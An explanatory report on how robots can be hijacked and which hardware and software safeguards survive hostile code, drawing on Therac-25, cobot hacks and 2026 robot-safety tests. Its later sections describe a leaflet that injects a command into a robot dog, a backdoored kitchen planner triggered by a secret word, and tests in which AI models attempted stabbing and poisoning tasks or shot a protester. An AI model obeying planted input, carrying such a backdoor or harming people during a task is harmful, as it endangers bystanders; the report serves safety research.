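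Most importantly, the database counts flaws, not machines. A mistake in a laboratory toolkit and a mistake in a vacuum that millions of people own each count as one record. The records also reflect where researchers have looked. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get, so a more expensive maker may have a cleaner record because fewer people have tried to break into its products. The organisers also have a commercial interest, since researchers at VicOne, a security company, run the related Robotic Hacking Village and the company helped to build the database. The counts are still good evidence that attackers rarely need contact with the hardware, but they are a poor guide to how many robots a stranger could take over.

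### How a signed update works, and where it fails

Signed updates are the main defence against someone replacing a device's software. The maker keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into every device. To issue an update, the maker calculates a hash of the new software, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one bit. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The device calculates the hash of the software it receives, uses the public key to check it against the signature, and installs the software only if they match.

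RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, can illustrate this with tiny numbers. The maker picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. Suppose the hash is 4:

1. The maker calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
2. The device calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides it by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so it accepts the update.

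An attacker who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and use it to find the private exponent, 7. Multiplying 7 by the public exponent, 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to find the prime factors of a well-chosen one. Real systems also add safeguards to the calculation.

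The mathematics behind digital signatures is usually the strongest part of the check. If someone steals the private key, or an insider misuses it, every device that relies on that key will accept the software they sign as genuine. Some devices check an update when it arrives but do not check the stored software each time they start, and some will accept an old signed version with a known flaw. The component that does the checking can also be faulty. Anthropic's Claude models recently found a flaw, since patched, in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip of the kind that checks firmware.

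Signing updates also blocks only one route of attack. The attacks on the Unitree, Shark and Ghost robots needed no forged update because they used set-up messages, cloud commands and an open control page. Checking the software at every start might have stopped hostile software from surviving a restart, but it would not have prevented the initial break-in.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

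The mathematics itself came into question on 2 December 2026, when the US Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and the National Security Agency disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. In consultation with the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but they still asked industry to upgrade quickly.

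Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic added that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Nobody has publicly named the affected methods. It is unclear whether the discoveries break those methods or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

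The connection with robots is therefore indirect. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that separate NSA guidance told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software. The guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and the government does not currently approve any of them for such systems. A forged robot update remains hypothetical, whereas researchers have already taken over robots whose makers left out a login or an ownership check.

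If a signature method did fail, an attacker could write malicious firmware that devices would accept as the maker's own, but would still have to deliver it by one of the same routes as before. Only devices still in service when someone became able to forge signatures would be at risk. Encrypted messages are different, because a spy can record them today and read them years later.

Cars and industrial controllers often stay in use for fifteen years or more, so some may still be running when their signature method is no longer secure. The maker can replace that method with an ordinary update only while it is still sound. After that, the device can't distinguish the maker's repair from an attacker's forgery. If the old key or the checking routine is in permanent memory, the maker may have to replace a part by hand. The NSA warned of "costly hardware replacement" where buyers fail to plan for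 this. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency's advisory tells organisations to identify equipment they cannot patch.

The recommended replacements are post-quantum methods, which rely on different mathematics and are also meant to resist future quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic say the new weaknesses do not affect these methods. But two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic had published a separate theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards, including ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. The attack has no practical use at present, but it is a reason to build devices that can change methods more than once. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June requires US agencies to move the signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2031. The order does not cover home robots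 or most factory machines, so their owners depend on makers that have a confirmed fix for only about half of the robot flaws already on record.

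## Which safeguards still work when the software is hostile?

An attacker with write access to a machine controls every safeguard that depends on its software. A useful way to find out what would still stop a dangerous action is to assume that the attacker has rewritten all of the code. Some machines would then have almost nothing left to protect people, while others have a steel block, a fuse or a separate circuit that works the same way whatever the main program does.

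### Safeguards that software can switch off

Most modern robots limit their own speed in software. A sensor on each motor reports its speed, and the program cuts the power if that speed exceeds a stored maximum. An attacker can raise the maximum or delete the check. With a virtual fence, the robot calculates its position and stops before it crosses a boundary that exists only as a list of coordinates. The no-go zones that owners draw on a robot vacuum's map work this way.

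Collision avoidance depends on software. A camera, laser scanner or radar detects an obstacle, and the software changes the robot's path if the obstacle is in the way. Hostile software could ignore the obstacle or steer towards it, so an attacker could use the sensors that protect people to aim at them. Many collaborative arms have no sensors for detecting people. They detect a collision from an unexpected change in the motor current and then stop, but software controls that response too.

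Software safeguards let a robot slow down only when someone approaches, so it gets more work done than one that is always slow, and they let an installer move a virtual fence without tools. They also prevent many accidents, but they depend on nobody having tampered with the program.

### Safeguards that software cannot switch off

| Safeguard | How it works | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
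| Weak motor | The motor and gears cannot produce more than a certain force | Injuries from a sharp or hot tool |
| Fuse | A thin conductor melts and breaks the circuit when too much current flows | Injuries at ordinary currents |
| Mechanical stop | A metal block or pin prevents a joint from turning any further | Injuries within the remaining range |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | A button breaks the circuit that keeps the motors powered | Injuries before anyone presses it |
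| Independent safety controller | A separate computer cuts the power if the machine breaks a limit | An attack that also reaches the separate computer |

A weak motor is the most dependable of these because nothing has to detect the danger or react to it. For a simple arm, ignoring friction, the greatest force at a given point is F = τN/r, where τ is the motor's maximum torque (turning force), N is the gear ratio and r is the distance from the joint. A motor that produces 0.1 newton-metres, with 100:1 gears, can push with 20 newtons half a metre from the joint. Software cannot change any of those numbers. However, at 5 centimetres the same motor can push with 200 newtons, which could still pinch a finger badly.

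Fuses usually protect wiring, not people. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a fuse limits the torque the motor can sustain, but many fuses let a brief surge through. A mechanical stop can keep a robot arm away from a walkway if it is strong enough to stop the arm in motion, but it can't keep the arm away from someone who has stepped inside the fence.

In a typical hard-wired emergency stop, current flows through the button to an electromagnet that holds a heavy switch closed. Pressing the button interrupts the current, a spring opens the switch and the motors lose power. The brakes usually need electricity to stay open, so they clamp shut as well. A broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. Some machines let the main controller slow the motors before the power goes off, because an abrupt halt could damage the machine or drop its load. Hostile software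 could misuse that short delay but could not extend it if a separate timer cuts the power.

Some red buttons only send the main computer a request to stop, which hostile software can ignore. Two machines with identical buttons may therefore give very different protection.

An independent safety controller has its own processor, often two that check each other, and ideally its own sensors. It only checks a few conditions, such as whether a gate is open or an arm is moving too fast, and cuts the power if it finds a problem. The controller also runs software, so it remains independent only if an attacker who has taken over the main computer cannot rewrite that software. In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

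### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 accidents show what can happen when a manufacturer replaces hardware interlocks with software. The machine's software was faulty, though nobody had attacked it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong from official documents, lawsuits and other records.

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much more intense electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the target and other equipment into the beam's path. If the intense beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on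 its software instead.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six people that Leveson and Turner knew of, in Georgia, Ontario, Washington state and Texas. Some of them died and others had serious injuries. They traced the accidents they could explain to two different errors:

- In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake in March 1986 and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed the correction because it was still setting up the magnets, which took about eight seconds. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", an error that operators had no good way to interpret. Doctors had prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000. The same thing happened to another patient three weeks later. Both died.
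- In Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the software skipped its check of the turntable. It used a one-byte counter to decide whether the check was necessary, with zero meaning that it was not. One byte can hold numbers only up to 255, so the counter returned to zero every 256th time the program added one. An operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. This patient also died.

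The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler deaths, but on that machine it was only a nuisance because the hardware shut the beam off. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers sometimes tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, then not at all for months. Nobody had noticed the error until after the Tyler accidents, when a physicist there worked out that the students' unusual typing was triggering it.

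AECL's original safety analysis had assigned a probability of four in a billion to the computer selecting the wrong mode, without justifying the number. The company was slow to accept that the machine was at fault, and Leveson and Turner credit the hospitals that used it with finding the problems and forcing a response. The eventual repairs included a circuit that detected unsafe radiation levels and shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

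Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 radiation therapy accidents, concluded that it was misleading to blame a software error and stop there. The manufacturer, AECL, had fixed one error after another without making the machine safe, and they wrote that "there will always be another bug". They argued that safety depends on the whole system, so code that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. A system therefore has to remain safe despite errors in its software. They also recommended building checks into the software itself.

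Those software checks would be much less useful against an attacker, who could rewrite them along with the rest of the software. The single-pulse circuit would work equally well against an attack or an accidental error. An attacker also wouldn't have to wait for an operator to type quickly or for a counter to reach 256. The argument for hardware interlocks is therefore stronger for hostile software than for the accidental errors that Leveson and Turner studied.

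Manufacturers have not widely adopted the lesson. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces standard hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and often controls the hardware backups that remain. She gave no figures for how common this is, but she had spent those decades investigating accidents and reading accident reports. In every software-related accident she had seen, someone had used a risk calculation to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen.

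### Turning off a robot arm's safety settings

In 2017, researchers showed that software safeguards on a collaborative arm could fail in a deliberate attack. Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive had found nearly 50 flaws in robots and robot software from six companies. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017) describes how six flaws together gave an attacker control of Universal Robots' UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms. The attacker needed a network connection to the arm but no password or physical contact. The proof of concept changed the arm's safety limits, removed its virtual fences, disabled emergency buttons and sensors, and made the arm swing wildly.

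The attack also defeated a check that installers use to see whether anyone has changed the safety settings. According to IOActive, a Canadian laboratory had shown that even the UR5, one of the smaller models, could fracture a skull at slow speeds. The buttons in the demonstration sent signals to the robot's safety system, so the result is weak evidence about a button that directly cuts power to the motors. Apa also developed the attack on the manufacturer's simulator, and no one was near a moving arm.

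IOActive had told the manufacturers about the flaws in January 2017. By August, Rethink Robotics had fixed its arms but Universal Robots had not, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*. A manager at Universal Robots told Dark Reading (*How to Hack a Robot*) that the company was aware of the report and that its products went through rigorous safety certification, but the certification did not stop the attack. Apa said some hardware flaws in the robots he had studied, such as exposed ports, could not be fixed without a new version of the robot. He and Cerrudo knew of no real attacks on robots at the time.

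The company responded much better to a similar problem in 2026. On 11 May, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs its arms, along with an update that fixed it. The flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let anyone who could reach a particular network service run commands on the robot's computer without logging in. An attacker could use the flaw only if the owner had turned that service on, and company firewalls normally block direct access from the internet. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

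Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks are often poorly divided, so getting initial access may not be hard. An attacker could then take over one arm, which might endanger people, or a whole fleet. She said the vulnerable computer runs the arm's "application layer", but neither she nor the company said whether an attacker could then change the safety settings, as IOActive had done. Together, the two cases show at most that outsiders could still take over the main computer nine years later, and that owners should not count on settings stored there.

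### Exploding pagers and the limits of small devices

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The Lebanese health ministry reported that week that the explosions had killed 37 people and injured about 3,000.

Within days of the pager explosions in Lebanon, the country's mission to the United Nations wrote to the Security Council that a preliminary investigation had found explosives planted in the devices before they reached the country. Electronic messages set off the explosives. Many early reports had guessed that hackers made the batteries overheat, and a Hezbollah official suggested to the Wall Street Journal that malicious software might have heated the pagers until they blew up. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that November that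 he had approved the operation.

The pagers worked as weapons because the attackers had changed their hardware. The message was only a trigger, and an ordinary pager that received it would have beeped.

A 15-watt-hour phone battery stores 54,000 joules, hundreds of times the kinetic energy of a walking humanoid. But the injury depends on how quickly the energy comes out. A failing lithium battery usually releases its energy over seconds or minutes, as heat, flame and burning gas. If the phone battery released all its energy in ten seconds, the average power would be 5,400 watts, about as much as two electric kettles. It could cause serious burns or start a house fire. An explosive, by contrast, releases its energy in a tiny fraction of a second, which produces a blast wave and throws fragments.

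Hostile software would also have difficulty starting the fire. A phone's battery pack normally has its own protection circuit, which disconnects the battery if the voltage or current goes outside set limits, whatever the phone's main program is doing. In 2011 the security researcher Charlie Miller showed he could rewrite the firmware in the batteries of Apple laptops. He ruined several batteries but did not set any on fire. A fire may still be possible, especially in a cheap device without proper protection.

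Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, which had defective batteries rather than faulty software, gives some idea of the harm phone batteries can do when they fail. When Samsung recalled about 1.9 million of the phones in the United States in October 2016, the US consumer safety regulator's notice listed 96 reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. If an attacker found a way to make phone batteries fail, many more might overheat, but the individual injuries would probably be similar.

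A claim that hackers can turn ordinary phones into bombs needs evidence that an unmodified phone can release energy fast enough to explode. The pager attack doesn't provide it, because those pagers were tampered with before sale. The attack does show that an organisation able to do this can put deadly devices in thousands of pockets, and that inspecting the software would not necessarily reveal them. Larger batteries are a separate case because an electric scooter's battery can hold more than 20 times as much energy as a phone's, and a fire in a hallway can trap people.

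### RAND's proposals for safer robots

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has proposed restrictions that would limit what an attacker could use. Its paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses a future in which artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) takes control of millions of capable robots. That threat is hypothetical, but several of the proposals would also protect people from an ordinary hacker.

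Their main design principle is least functionality, which they borrow from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software that it needs for its job, and a manufacturer should have to justify each addition. A robot that never has to pick anything up would have no hands. It would also get no unnecessary sensors, spare joints or extra computing power. The other proposals relevant to existing machines are:

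- limits on speed, range of motion and torque, for example a weaker grip for robots that lift elderly people
- software updates only while a robot is at rest and physically connected to an authorised charging station
- no wireless reception except from authorised sources, such as an encrypted channel for a human controller
- receivers that can order a malfunctioning robot to shut down safely, first avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure, and finally moving to a safe place to wait for repair

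The proposals leave open details that would determine how well these work against hostile software. A torque limit built into a motor is permanent, but one stored in a settings file could disappear in the same way as the limits on the UR arms. A safe-shutdown receiver would need its own connection to the motors' power, or hostile software could ignore it. But cutting the power could make a drone or a humanoid fall, and moving the robot to a safe place requires working software. The receiver would also be a new target, because an attacker who could imitate the shutdown signal could stop a whole fleet.

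Requiring updates to be wired would block one route of attack, although a compromised charging station could still deliver bad software. Vermeer and colleagues argue that the rule would ensure regular updates and prevent faulty ones from taking effect while a robot is moving. The rule would not help with flaws in a maker's cloud service, such as the one that exposed Shark's vacuums to each other's commands.

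The economic cost is harder to avoid. The mobility, strength and dexterous hands that make a robot useful also make it dangerous if misused. Vermeer and colleagues concede that few, if any, broad restrictions would reduce the risk without hurting competitiveness. They therefore want most limits to depend on where a robot works. For example, a robot vacuum could operate freely in homes, under extra rules on a military base and not at all in a command centre.

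They also expect trouble with enforcement. Governments and companies would first have to agree that the restrictions were necessary. Malicious builders would ignore them, and legitimate companies might follow the wording of a ban but not its purpose. There could be too many robots to inspect. These objections are strongest against bans on whole combinations of abilities. A requirement for a hard-wired stop or a weaker motor is easier to enforce, because an inspector can test a sample of the product before it goes on sale.

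### What current rules require

The main new rules on robot safety and product security take effect in stages:

| Rule | What it adds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Cybersecurity requirements for industrial robots, where security affects safety | Published February 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
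| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines must withstand foreseeable malicious interference | 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Security requirements for new connected products | 11 December 2027 |
| AI safeguards for machinery | Details not yet settled | EU deadline of August 2028 |

ISO 10218 is a voluntary standard, though a law or a customer's contract can make it binding. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate clauses on mechanical, electromechanical and software-based ways to limit a robot's movement. It requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also divides robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed. Most fall into Class II, which has stricter requirements than those for the weaker, slower robots in Class I,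 according to *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) by IDEC, which sells machine safety equipment.

ISO 10218 covers workplaces closed to the public. Part 1 excludes, among other things, consumer products, medical robots, and service robots in places open to the public. A humanoid robot in a fenced factory may therefore have to meet requirements that would not apply to the same model in a shop.

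The European Union's legally binding Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring the kind of safeguard that the Therac-25 lacked. Manufacturers must first try to design out hazards, then add protective measures against any remaining risk, and only then rely on warnings. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Machines must protect safety-critical software from corruption and record any changes to it. Nothing may interfere with stopping the moving parts, and users must be able to isolate a machine from all its energy sources. For a machine with a plug, unplugging it is enough if the operator can see that the plug stays out.

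The regulation does not require every stop to work without software, so a manufacturer could try to meet these requirements with a well-protected safety controller. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

The rules for AI in machinery are less settled. In May 2026, EU lawmakers removed machines and their AI safety components from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, to avoid duplication. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write replacement requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, European trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers without equivalent protection in the meantime. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not apply the emergency brake. Their objection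 is reasonable for failures of that kind, but the Machinery Regulation's provisions on malicious interference do not depend on the missing AI rules.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device, though not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers already have to give a first report within 24 hours. This duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the technical requirements take effect, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

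Older machines will benefit less from the act. Apart from the reporting duty, its requirements generally apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). The reporting duty covers older products even after the manufacturer stops supporting them, but the duty to deal with flaws ends with the support period. A company may therefore have to tell the authorities that attackers are exploiting a flaw in an old robot without having to fix it.

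## Could a hijacked robot find and reach a person?

Munroe expected doors to stop most of the robots in his imagined uprising. Any that could work a doorknob would still have to get over a rubber threshold, and hours later most of them would be in nearby bathrooms, attacking a paper towel dispenser they had mistaken for a human. His robots could not walk, handle objects or see well enough to reach anyone. By late 2026 the best robots walk well, and ordinary software can pick out a person in a camera image. But the robots' hands are still clumsy, and they often cope badly with anything unexpected in a room.

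### Walking, doors and batteries

The newest measurements are in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which tested general-purpose language models controlling a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice runs at a task, then ten scored runs in rooms it had not seen. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run. A simulated floor is easier than a real one, but *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new American nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, also describes real four-legged and humanoid robots as walking on uneven ground with "remarkable robustness", so a rubber threshold is no longer much of an obstacle to them.

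The same models did far worse when they had to use the simulated robot's hands. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

To open a door, a robot has to handle objects as well as move around. In 2018 Boston Dynamics released a video of a robot dog with an arm opening a door and holding it for another robot. explain xkcd's *1955* notes that this seemed to weaken Munroe's reassurance about doors. But a video of one success does not show how often the robot fails. In 2024 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested a wheeled robot with one arm on doors, drawers and fridges around their campus. It opened unfamiliar ones about half the time at first and 95% of the time after practising on them, but a hijacked robot would not usually get that practice.

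Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* advised anyone chased by a two-legged robot to go into a room and close the door. That is still good advice, and locking the door is better. But the shops and parks where humanoids have begun to work have few closed doors between robots and visitors.

Limited battery life rules out a prolonged attack, but it doesn't protect someone standing beside the robot, who is in danger in the first few seconds. Unitree advertises about two hours for the G1, enough to travel 14 kilometres at 2 metres per second, though a real robot would cover less distance because it would have to slow down, turn and recover from stumbles.

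### Three ways to aim a robot

A robot that can walk to a person still needs something to direct it there.

| Method | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted motion | Commands fixed in advance, and a person in the expected place | The person or the robot is not where the script assumes |
| Teleoperation | A live picture, a quick connection and a human operator | The signal drops or lags, or there are more robots than operators |
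| An AI model that perceives and plans | Camera images, and a model on the robot or on a server it can reach | The model is slow, misreads the scene or refuses |

A robot following scripted motions is the closest to Munroe's blind machines. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) includes an accidental example. In August 2025 the AI company asked two teams of its staff, none of them robotics experts, to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. One team told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog headed straight for the other team until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

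The robot dog needed no camera because the people were sitting in its path. But a scripted route quickly becomes less accurate with distance. A robot that sets off 5 degrees off course will be 44 centimetres to one side after 5 metres and 87 centimetres after 10. It also won't adjust if the person stands up and leaves.

A human operator can correct both errors. If the picture takes half a second in total to reach the operator and the command to return, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 70 centimetres before the robot responds, but the operator can learn to allow for this. Teleoperation solves most of the aiming problem for a single robot, but it occupies one operator for the whole attack.

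### The humanoid that rushed at a reporter

In the best demonstration of a hijacked robot attacking a person, a human operator controlled the robot. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its own controller. Under Qu's command, it then rushed at the journalist, swinging its fist.

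Xiao Xuangan, also of Darknavy, said the hacker first takes control of the robot remotely, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. The second step matters more here because an intruder may then not be limited to the moves the official controller offers. Darknavy's team also took an hour to gain control of a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics, another Chinese company.

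Qiao reports no injury. The conditions were easy, because the reporter was close by and Qu decided where to send the robot. The demonstration shows write access, reach and aim together in one commercial humanoid, but not that the robot could have searched a building or kept up with someone running away. If a machine of that size walked into someone, the impact would be well above the pain limits for collaborative robots, so a hijacked humanoid in an open room is a capability threat, at least for bruises and falls. Nobody has publicly shown that one could do worse to a person who is trying to get away.

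In a crowd, a robot can reach a person by moving in almost any direction, and robots have already hit people without being hacked. Xu Zikai, a researcher interviewed by Qiao, said that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing that August, and that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company.

### How well AI models steer

An attacker without the time or skill to steer a robot might give the job to an AI model. In 2025 that would have worked badly. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could run a small wheeled robot that had to deliver butter in an office. Each model tried each of the job's six tasks five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs. Three people steering the same robot through a web page averaged 95%, without being told the tasks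 or the layout of the rooms in advance.

One of the six tasks resembles finding a person. The robot went to a user's marked location on the map, where it had to notice that the user had moved and ask where they were. Every model failed every time, while the human operators always succeeded. The models also had trouble with stairs. One drove off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning to the researchers.

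Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Anthropic's robot dog tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without a human team. Opus 4.7 finished four of the tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the original team that had AI help and 361 minutes for the team without it. Ten months earlier, the company's best model had failed to connect to the robot by itself. A researcher still had to plug in the laptop and approve Opus 4.7's commands, and nobody was trying to keep the model out. Even so, an attacker who has already broken into an unfamiliar robot also has to get its camera and motors working, which non-experts had struggled with for a full day.

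Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but controlled it poorly. Nudging a rolling ball to a particular spot requires constant small corrections, and so does following a person. The failure is only partly reassuring, though, because bumping into someone takes less finesse than moving a ball gently.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is better at fine movements than earlier general models. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra can specify exact positions for a robot's gripper, which earlier general models had to leave to a specialised robotics model, and that it briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of such specialised models. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka on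 a real two-armed robot. Astra picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task.

Astra's main weakness is speed. Williams reports that it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than 4 metres in three seconds, so an arm or humanoid that relies on Astra for each movement will keep reaching for places the person has left. The model is also far too large to run on a robot, so it can't control one if the connection drops. An attacker could use a large model to choose the target and a small, fast one on the robot to control its movements. Robot makers already divide the work this way, but small models are worse at handling unexpected situations.

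In the Artificial Analysis simulation, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first with 61 successes in 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. The tasks included playing a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus, and none involved a moving person. A hijacked robot that could search for, catch and injure someone without a human at the controls is a hypothetical threat, because nobody has shown those abilities working together in a robot now on sale. Drones that home in on a target by themselves are much closer to doing this, since they can fly over obstacles that would stop a walking robot.

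### Changing what the robot decides to do

An attacker may not need to steer a robot that already works near people if a stranger can influence its planning model. Two demonstrations in 2026 took this approach.

VicOne, a robot security company, demonstrated at a conference in Taiwan how a printed leaflet could hijack a robot dog. iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) reports that VicOne's researchers had trained the dog to respond to pictures. It took up a fighting stance when it saw a boxer and made a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a smiling woman. When a researcher covered the picture of the woman with a leaflet containing text about combat, the dog punched.

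VicOne's chief executive said the dog's model made the decision itself, whereas the robots in many other demonstrations were remote-controlled. But VicOne had trained that model, and the punch was already one of the two responses it had learned. The leaflet made it choose the wrong one. The dog did not look for anybody to hit, and a commercial robot that has never learned to punch would have no similar response to switch to. The finding is more worrying for a robot whose ordinary work includes dangerous movements, such as cutting or carrying hot liquids. An attacker does not need to break into the robot, and owners cannot control every poster and newspaper that its camera will see.

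Researchers at Binghamton University in New York studied a kitchen robot that uses a language model to turn a spoken request into a plan (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). When asked to cut an apple, the model lists six steps, from finding the apple to cutting it, and the robot carries them out. The researchers tampered with the model so that it behaved normally until a request contained a secret trigger word. It then produced a plan that sent the knife to an artificial hand.

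This attack needs much deeper access than one that uses a leaflet. The attacker has to alter the model before the robot uses it, perhaps as a supplier or by offering a corrupted copy for download. The robot can already find objects, hold a knife and cut, so the attacker only has to change what it cuts. The artificial hand stayed still, but a person would usually move theirs away.

The Binghamton team also designed a defence that uses a language model to catch a harmful plan before the robot carries it out. This could work well against a tampered planner if the checking model comes from a different source. But like any software safeguard, it would have to run on its own computer to keep working if an attacker took full control of the robot.

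### Whether the model would refuse

Companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests, which should hinder an attacker who uses one to control a robot. In September 2026, the testing group Robocurve tested this safeguard on real robot arms in a benchmark called RoboHarm. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that the testers made direct requests and used no special tricks to get around the models' safety training.

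The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster and mixing household chemicals that produce a toxic gas. Each of three models had 20 tries at each task. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results:

- GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful task in 97% of trials and completed 62% of those attempts. With the doll, it made 19 attempts in 20 trials and completed 17.
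- Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20% of trials, attempted the task in the other 80% and completed 34%.
- MolmoAct2, an openly available model built for robots, never refused but completed only 6%.

Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) adds that 20 of the 22 explicit refusals came from one model on one task. Fable therefore seems to have refused one task every time and attempted the other four every time. A doll on a table is an easy target, and a model might treat a request to stab one as harmless play, but the toaster and the chemicals would have been dangerous regardless.

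Other tests suggest that models judge danger less well when they control a robot than when they answer in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations in both forms. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen in homes.

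The results also vary sharply between models. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. An earlier version of Astra rarely refused in RoboHarm, but the tests are too different to show that the newer version is safer. Nobody in the delivery test asked the robot to hurt anyone, whereas a hijacker would.

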